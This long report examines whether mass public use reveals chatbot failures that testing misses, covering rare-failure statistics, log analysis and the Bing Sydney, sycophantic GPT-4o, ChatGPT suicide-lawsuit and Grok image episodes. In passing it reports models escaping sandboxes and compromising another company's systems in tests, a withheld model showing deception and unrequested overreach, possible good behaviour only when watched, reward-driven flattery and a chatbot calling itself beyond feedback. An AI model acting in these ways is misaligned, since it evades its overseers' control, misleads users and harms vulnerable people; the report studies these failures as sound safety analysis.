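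That ratio is a poor guide to ChatGPT. A product brings in revenue and shows rivals that there is a market, so it probably speeds up AI much more than a table of test results does. It also informs people less accurately, because they see only the answers to their own questions. But it reaches hundreds of millions of people who will never read an evaluation. With either kind of openness, knowing that a model is dangerous reduces risk only if someone acts on that knowledge, and Christiano's estimate assumes that governments and laboratories will.

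### Whether the lessons carry over

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, bases its case for early release on a view about the pace of progress. The company used to picture AGI as a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If progress came that way, developers could prepare only by treating weak models with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI now explains its handling of GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because observers judged it harmful or helpful depending on which kind of progress they expected.

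But gradual progress is not enough for lessons to carry over. OpenAI studied GPT-2 with disinformation in mind, which led it to look for the wrong things when GPT-3 arrived only a year later. Chatbots and agents differ even more than those two models did. A billion conversations may teach a developer a lot about false answers but very little about whether a model with access to someone's email will stay within its instructions. A stronger model might also recognise when it is being watched and behave better, which would make it look safer than it is.

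OpenAI concedes part of this. The same document describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The best reply is that methods may transfer even when specific findings do not. Running a public service gives a company practice in monitoring misuse and correcting a model quickly, which theory alone does not provide, and it will need those skills whatever the next failure is. But they will help only if that failure leaves time for a correction.

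### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

OpenAI earns money from early release, so it may have chosen the product first and the safety argument afterwards. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's 2019 statements about GPT-2 included the idea of learning from release in stages, a year before the company had a product to sell. When it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it gave both commercial and safety reasons. The stronger claim that deployment generally helps safety came after that first product.

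In 2022 OpenAI argued that safety and commercial success often go together. It had developed InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, for safety research, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. The company admitted that the two aims would sometimes conflict, for instance when a more powerful system needed longer testing, which would delay profits. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make its argument false, but it matters because the company also decides when the argument applies. The most informative cases are therefore those in which OpenAI must delay or give up a launch for safety. It waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4, and it went further in 2026.

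### Practice in 2026

OpenAI's releases in 2026 came with many more conditions than ChatGPT's. In June the US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). In August the company paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

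On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explained that it had also become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

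The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra weakens the claim that developers need the public to find a model's faults, because OpenAI's own tests found deception and overreach before any customer had used the model. Experience with released agents may have taught the testers what to look for, which would support iterative deployment, but outsiders cannot easily check this. The tests also do not rule out faults they were not designed to find.

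The argument for early release assumes that the stakes are low, and that premise is the hardest to defend. The argument was always conditional, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about a model that can break into well-protected systems. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its "Critical" rating and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The company still practises iterative deployment, but a model now has to pass tests of its behaviour before public release.

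Cancelling a flagship product is expensive, so the decision is some evidence about motives, but not strong evidence. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Beaumont noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of growing pressure on the industry.

Withholding a model does not remove the problem of consent either. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI described internal tests in which its models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, which had not agreed to take part. The same paper calls for laboratories and governments to pace development together, which implies that one company's caution is not enough. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause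 alongside rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult.

When a company holds a model back, the public also learns about its faults only from what the company chooses to disclose. To reduce that dependence, OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. These assessors can study systems that ordinary users never see, but they cannot reproduce the variety of a billion users' requests.

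## How can mass use reveal failures that testing misses?

Before release, a developer might test a new model in ten thousand conversations. If the public then has a billion conversations a day with it, users will have that many in under a second. A failure too rare to appear in the tests can occur many times on the first day.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs in any one conversation with probability p, and conversations do not affect each other. A single conversation passes without the failure with probability 1 − p, so n conversations all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is the remainder:

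P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in one in a million conversations on average, a test of ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of producing it at least once. That chance rises to 63% with a million conversations and 95% with three million. At a billion conversations a day, the failure would occur about 1,000 times a day on average.

The same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be after a developer runs n tests and sees no failures. Statisticians usually set the limit at the value of p for which a run with no failures would have had only a 5% chance, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the answer for large n is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After ten thousand conversations with no failures, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures a day at a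 billion conversations a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million tests with no failures.

Nuclear power engineers face the same problem. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that it takes about 46,000 failure-free trials to be 99% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Engineers ran a test of that size on the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. Littlewood adds that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the cautious course is to treat repaired software as a new program and start counting again. Chatbot developers update their models often, and on this view trials of the previous version don't count toward the updated one.

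### Rare faults in IBM's software

The best-known evidence on rare software faults is a 1984 study by Edward Adams, which used faults that IBM's customers had reported from 1975 to 1980 (Ladkin, 2005, *Taking Software Seriously*). Adams estimated the average time each fault would take to cause a failure and sorted the faults of nine products into eight classes. In the results, which Littlewood reprints, about a third of every product's faults fell into the rarest class. Each fault in this class would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Another 27% to 29% fell into the next class, at about once in 1,600 years. No single customer could expect to meet such a fault, but with 5,000 machines running, a once-in-5,000-years fault would cause a failure about once a year.

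Finding these faults improves overall reliability surprisingly little. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) calculated from Adams's data that removing more than 60% of a product's errors could reduce its failure rate by less than 3%. In the first product in Adams's table, the two classes of faults that cause failures most often held about 2% of the faults but would have caused roughly two-thirds of the failures. The third of faults that testing cannot reach would cause only about 1% of failures, which Ladkin overlooks when he concludes that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures.

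For chatbots, this means that mass use adds most where a failure is both rare and severe. At a billion conversations a day, a model that encourages a person's suicidal thoughts once in a million conversations would do so 1,000 times a day. A fault that misspells a name equally rarely is not worth searching for.

### Forecasting from small samples

A conventional program normally fails the same way each time it gets the same input under the same conditions. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer the hundredth time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this property to estimate risks that had not yet shown up in tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

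Their method starts by estimating, for each test question, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most questions have a tiny probability, and a few have a much higher one and account for much of the risk. The researchers take the ten highest, convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Near the top of the range the points fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of how dangerous the worst question would be among, say, a hundred times as many. The risk for a whole deployment then follows from the basic formula, with a separate probability for each question:

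P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

One set of experiments used questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single question was likely to get the instructions, because small probabilities add up over many questions.

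An estimate within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is more useful to a developer than a test that found nothing. Scale is a harder problem, because Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, whereas going from ten thousand test conversations to a billion real ones is a factor of 100,000. Their test and deployment questions also came from the same language model, while real users change what they ask as they learn what a chatbot can do. Finally, the method only works for behaviours that someone has already named. It can estimate how often a model will explain how to make a poison, but it can't detect a fault that nobody thought to look for.

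The same restriction applies to newer methods that try to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour on demand. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing them, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling the model until the behaviour appears and then training a copy on those examples.

### Why varied users matter as well as many

The basic formula uses the same failure probability for every conversation, but conversations differ. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is in Somali, and the model mistranslates a common medical term in one Somali conversation out of 100. The failure then occurs in one conversation in a million overall. A billion conversations in English would never reveal it, but 300 in Somali would have a 95% chance of doing so. A varied group of users can therefore find some failures that a much larger but more uniform group would miss.

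The example also shows that a developer who knew where to look could easily find the fault before release, but developers often don't know where to look. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, describe a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in a system for captioning images. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", an error that anyone who attends a mosque would spot at once. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives two reasons why experts miss such harms. They may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, or the harm may arise only when people use the system in a way the experts did not anticipate.

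### From occurrence to detection

A failure that occurs 1,000 times a day produces fewer than 1,000 reports, because a user has to notice that something is wrong, recognise it as a fault in the system rather than a misunderstanding, and report it. Someone else then has to connect that report with similar ones and act on them. The table below uses invented percentages to illustrate how quickly the number of cases shrinks for two failures that each occur 1,000 times a day.

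| Step | Chatbot switches language in mid-answer | Chatbot gives a plausible but wrong drug dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure occurs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| User notices something wrong | 95%, leaving 950 | 5%, leaving 50 |
| User recognises a fault in the system | 80%, leaving 760 | 40%, leaving 20 |
| User reports it | 1%, leaving about 8 | 5%, leaving 1 |

The harmless failure gets eight times as many reports as the dangerous one, even though the people who recognise the wrong dose are five times as likely to report it. Reporting rates this low are plausible, since by one estimate users report perhaps one in 40 medical device failures.

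The single report about a wrong dose also arrives among many reports that don't describe new faults. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering on the blog *The Shape of Code*, mentions one study in which 43% of reported faults were really requests for improvements, and notes that people report the same fault repeatedly. An employee who reads one complaint about a dose may reasonably treat it as an ordinary hallucination. After a month there would be about thirty such complaints, enough to suggest a pattern, but only if the same person or program reviewed them all.

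Other software avoids much of this loss because a program can report its own crash. By 2010 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million automatic crash reports a day, and no user had to work out what had gone wrong. A chatbot that gives a false answer keeps running normally, so the error doesn't trigger an automatic report.

### How Twitter users investigated image cropping

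Users can connect cases themselves if they can see what others have found. Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing, in which people detect, investigate and try to explain a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. They divide the process into four phases: a user happens to notice something odd, the user tells other people, the group proposes and tests explanations, and someone acts to address the problem.

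Their main example is the tool Twitter used to crop pictures for previews. A neural network predicted which part of an image people were most likely to look at, and the tool centred the preview there. In September 2020, a researcher named Colin Madland was tweeting about a different problem: the video-call service Zoom was failing to recognise a Black colleague's face. He posted a screenshot of both men, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. When he flipped the image so that the two men changed sides, the preview still left out his colleague, so the position of the faces did not explain the crop.

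Another user posted a long picture with Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, so a user swapped the ties and got McConnell again. People also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineering lead told them that the tool did not use facial recognition, which ruled out another explanation.

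Twitter had tested its cropping tool for bias before using it. After users' experiments reached the press, the company said it would rely less on automatic cropping and give people more control over their pictures. The users needed no knowledge of neural networks, and they could run each test in a few moments on the same site where they discussed the results. They could not measure how large the bias was from hand-picked photographs, but they gave Twitter a specific problem to investigate.

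Luck and timing also mattered. In January 2019, another user noticed that the same tool cropped the heads off two women in a picture but kept those of two men. Few people joined in, and Twitter did not change the tool. Shen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including the attention to racial justice in 2020, but leave the question open.

### What private chats hide

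Two review sites show that the publicity a fault gets depends heavily on whether users can talk to each other. When guests on Booking.com gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category, the site calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. Many guests noticed this independently, but they could tell others only by writing about it in their hotel reviews. The fault got little publicity, though Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

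On Yelp, business owners suspected that the site was hiding favourable reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising, and they compared their experiences on its forums. Almost 700 lawsuits followed, but none succeeded and nobody proved the bias. Open discussion helps a suspicion spread whether or not it is correct, so someone still has to check it.

Chatbot users are more like the hotel guests, because each sees only their own conversations and cannot tell whether a strange answer is a one-off. Repeating someone else's test is also harder than it was with Twitter's cropping tool, because a chatbot's answers vary. A person who copies a question from a screenshot may get a good answer and conclude that the screenshot was fake.

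Some failures are obvious from a single case, as when Google Photos labelled a man's Black friends as "gorillas". Other harms show up only in a comparison. The researcher Latanya Sweeney found that a search for her own name brought up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record, but she had to search for many other names to find out whether the advertisements discriminated against Black people. Similarly, if a chatbot advised women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men, each user would see one reasonable-looking figure. Someone would have to compare many answers to see the bias.

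### Ratings, complaints, screenshots and the press

The easiest way to report a chatbot's failure is to press the thumbs-down button under an answer. Developers collect huge numbers of these ratings, but a rating seldom shows what was wrong. People also tend to rate flattering answers highly, which contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. A written complaint has more detail, but only the company sees it, so the sender never learns whether other users have reported the same failure.

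Screenshots on social media most resemble the Twitter experiments, because strangers can compare them. But people mostly share what is funny or shocking, so they are less likely to post a slightly wrong tax calculation. Journalists can check a case, look for others and question a company that might ignore a single customer, as they did when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023. Incident databases preserve some of these cases for later study.

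### Searching the logs

The developer can also search conversations that nobody reported. Having employees read them would be slow and intrusive, so Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. A final check removes any description that still contains private details.

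In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed those topics with 94% accuracy. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic has used Clio to find problems that no user could have reported. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and the company removed them. Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's own safety filters, which flagged people's CVs and combat statistics from the game *Dungeons & Dragons* as harmful but often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked for a translation. For this safety work, Anthropic keeps the small groups and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts.

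Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. To study ordinary use, they took a random sample of a million conversations, in which a one-in-a-million failure would appear once on average. Analysing a day's full billion conversations at the same price per conversation would cost nearly $490,000, and the 1,000 cases might still be scattered over hundreds of topics. Grouping conversations by what users asked for also puts a wrong answer about a drug dose in the same group as the right ones. If someone takes the wrong dose and falls ill, the developer will not find out from the logs unless the person returns to the chat and mentions it.

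## What failures have users brought to light, and how fast were they fixed?

Once a chatbot's failure is in the news, the company responsible usually acts within days or weeks, but the failure can take much longer to reach the news. That delay varied widely across four episodes between 2022 and 2026. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted users, and OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered them after an update. Families blamed long private conversations with ChatGPT for delusions and suicides. Grok made sexualised images of real people and posted them publicly.

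### Bing's hostile chatbot

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about Sydney, a chatbot the company was testing in its search engine, Bing. According to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot had turned rude when Gupta compared it to a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the thread, in which Sydney called itself "perfect and superior" and beyond feedback.

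The complaint went no further than the forum. According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), the customer service representative who answered was not sure what the post was about and asked whether it was a Bing issue. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Users had recognised the fault and reported it, but the representative seemed never to have heard of Sydney.

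Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023, and selected people in more than 169 countries tried it. Some soon met the same hostility. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him he was not happily married. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page.

Microsoft blamed the failures on long conversations in its review of the preview's first week, *The new Bing & Edge*. In chats of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it tended to copy the user's tone. That same week, users gave a thumbs-up in 71% of their ratings of Bing's answers. A failure that occurs only in long chats barely affects ratings averaged over all answers, and a tester who asked five questions at a time could have run thousands of tests without seeing it.

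Microsoft limited each chat to five turns on 17 February (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). A turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or Sydney.

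The cap kept people out of the conversations in which the model went wrong, but it did not repair the model. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that after a backlash on social media, Microsoft raised the limit to six turns and said it was working on a responsible way to bring back longer chats. By the end of March the limit was 20 turns, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

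Gupta's complaint became widely known only after Microsoft imposed the cap. Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company, found it and posted about it on 20 February. The day before, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin had written that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were genuine. But they closely resemble what other people encountered in February, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

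Microsoft officially said that it had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020", and that it had used what it learned there in the new product. Bloomberg reported that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies that dated back to November. Bloomberg's report is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's first account. Either Microsoft knew about the hostility and had not fixed it by February, or it had not read the complaints on its own website.

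Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta's experience partly supports Scott, because an ordinary user found the fault. But Microsoft did not need a worldwide preview to find it, since a limited trial had already produced the evidence. Microsoft introduced the cap 86 days after Gupta's post and ten days after people in 169 countries got access.

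### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI corrected a fault in ChatGPT's manner even faster in 2025, although its own tests had missed it. The fault came with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it.

Users noticed at once, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples they posted. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. When someone wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The absurd praise and the dangerous replies about medication had the same cause, so screenshots of the praise were also evidence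 about the more serious problem.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains each update, like the original ChatGPT, to earn high scores for its answers. According to the account, the score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users may give a thumbs-up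 just because an answer flatters them.

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give either a candid or a flattering answer. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. If w is the share of the total score that comes from user ratings, the totals are:

Candid answer: 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w

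Flattering answer: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

The candid answer scores higher when w is below 3/8. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even if the main signal still makes up more than half of the total.

OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this happened, and that the update weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, so the ratings were probably one cause among several.

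Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed prompts without real users. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company's written principles already included a rule against sycophancy, but nobody had turned it into a test that an update had to pass.

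In an A/B test, some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of everyone else. OpenAI looked at ratings, which of two answers people preferred and how much they used the product. The small group that tried the update seemed to like it. However, the test measured much the same thing that training had just rewarded. Because it measured only how pleased users were, it could not show that the model pleased them too much. In the example above, users would give the flattering answer 9 points and the candid one 4, and the company would take this as an improvement.

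The one warning came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model to see how it behaves. Some of them said that the update "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, though OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for some time. The company weighed these vague concerns against good test results and happy users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

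Users therefore helped cause the failure and then detected it. The same person could easily do both. Someone might enjoy a chatbot's compliment on Friday and give it a thumbs-up, then find it creepy on Sunday after seeing strangers post nearly identical ones.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to hold back updates over problems such as deception even when A/B tests look good, and to announce even small changes. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and that outsiders could not check them. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour is at least consistent with the promise.

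The rollback restored an earlier GPT-4o, which may also have been sycophantic. Users had reacted to a change from one week to the next. If a model had been somewhat too agreeable from the start, they would have had no earlier version to compare it with.

### Delusions and self-harm in private chats

The harm from an agreeable chatbot can build up over weeks of private conversation, and the person affected may recognise it later than the people around them. Someone who believes a chatbot has confirmed a great discovery or a conspiracy has no reason to press the thumbs-down button, so other people brought most of these cases to light.

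Journalists published some of the first reports of these failures. A 2025 *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Georgetown Law, described a man who suspected he was living in a false reality. ChatGPT encouraged the idea and told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. Another man, diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, formed a romantic attachment in his conversations with ChatGPT and later died after charging at police officers with a knife.

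Relatives found other cases by reading the chats of people who had died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November on behalf of six adults and one minor, the Associated Press reported. Four of those seven people had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

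A later case illustrates how little a family may see. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and died by suicide in April 2026. His father told a local outlet that the family had thought him "totally safe" (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Police examined the boy's devices, but the family went three months without information. The father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone after his son expressed suicidal thoughts.

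#### OpenAI's estimates

On 27 October 2025, between the Raine suit and the seven suits that followed, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates what percentage of users show signs of a crisis. The table below lists these estimates, and its last column applies them to the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
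| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added up. They are also uncertain, because it is hard to count something rare with an imperfect detector. If 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Most of the flagged users would not show these signs. An error rate of 0.2% would add about 1,000 more false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

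A more basic limitation is that the estimates count people in distress, whatever the cause. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal in any given week even without chatbots, and some probably turn to ChatGPT because they already feel that way. It may help some and harm others. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots, as March compared radiologists with other doctors.

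By these figures, if ChatGPT responded badly to only 1% of the users with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week.

OpenAI published the estimates together with a fix. More than 170 clinicians had helped it define good answers and train the model to give them. The company estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common, depending on the type of conversation. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the new version of GPT-5 met those standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. On conversations about suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%.

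OpenAI chose these test cases because models tend to fail on them, so the results are a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use. The company also wrote the standards and ran the automated scoring. As a partial check, clinicians compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, which suggests the right answer is sometimes unclear even to experts.

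OpenAI's more lasting change was to add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It had studied emotional reliance before, but had not yet made that research part of its release process when the sycophantic update came out in April.

#### What clinicians found

Doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, so they searched the hospital's records to find out how common this was. They classified 28 of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises the results, which appeared in October 2026.

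In 18 of the 28 cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse. In six, the delusion was about the chatbot. The chatbot rarely seemed to have triggered new symptoms. Of these patients, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. One of the researchers, Julia Sheffield, suggested that people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of strange new experiences.

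This is better evidence than individual stories, but it comes from one hospital, and the researchers used a clinically unvalidated rating system. They probably missed some cases, since the records would show chatbot use only if the patient mentioned it or a clinician asked. The researchers noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That timing is weak evidence against the model, because many more people were using chatbots by then, so most cases would have come late even if all models had been equally risky.

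*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of conversation records in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. This confirms that the failure is real and recurs. But the researchers started with delusional users, so their work cannot show how often chatbots reinforce such beliefs among all users, or how the people studied would have fared without a chatbot.

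#### What the courts have and have not decided

Lawsuits can make private conversations and company documents public, but slowly. Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), although other accounts give the number as twelve. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. In August, the San Francisco court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

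By December the coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules of product liability. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents.

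The rulings so far have been about procedure, and a judge who lets a case go ahead has not found the accusations true. There is good evidence that chatbots have reinforced delusions, and OpenAI reports that its models have sometimes answered people in crisis badly. The Vanderbilt researchers' judgement that chatbot use worsened some patients' psychosis is credible, but they did not compare those patients with similar patients who did not use a chatbot. Claims that ChatGPT caused particular deaths remain unproven. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many deaths or psychotic episodes would have been avoided without chatbots.

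### Grok's public images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on Musk's social network X. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* recounts that in late 2025 people began asking it to "undress" photographs of real women and children, and that the resulting images spread on X. This harmed the people in the pictures whether or not they used Grok themselves.

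Because the images were public, outsiders could study them without X's help. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Minimal attire is a broad category, and these figures don't measure how many images were illegal or made without consent. Still, the researchers had a rough measure of the problem within weeks. ChatGPT conversations are private, so the public had to wait for OpenAI to publish its own estimates.

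X first blamed the people making the requests. Early in January, its safety team warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users were responsible for what they asked for, but Grok could have refused, and X later added restrictions to try to stop it from complying.

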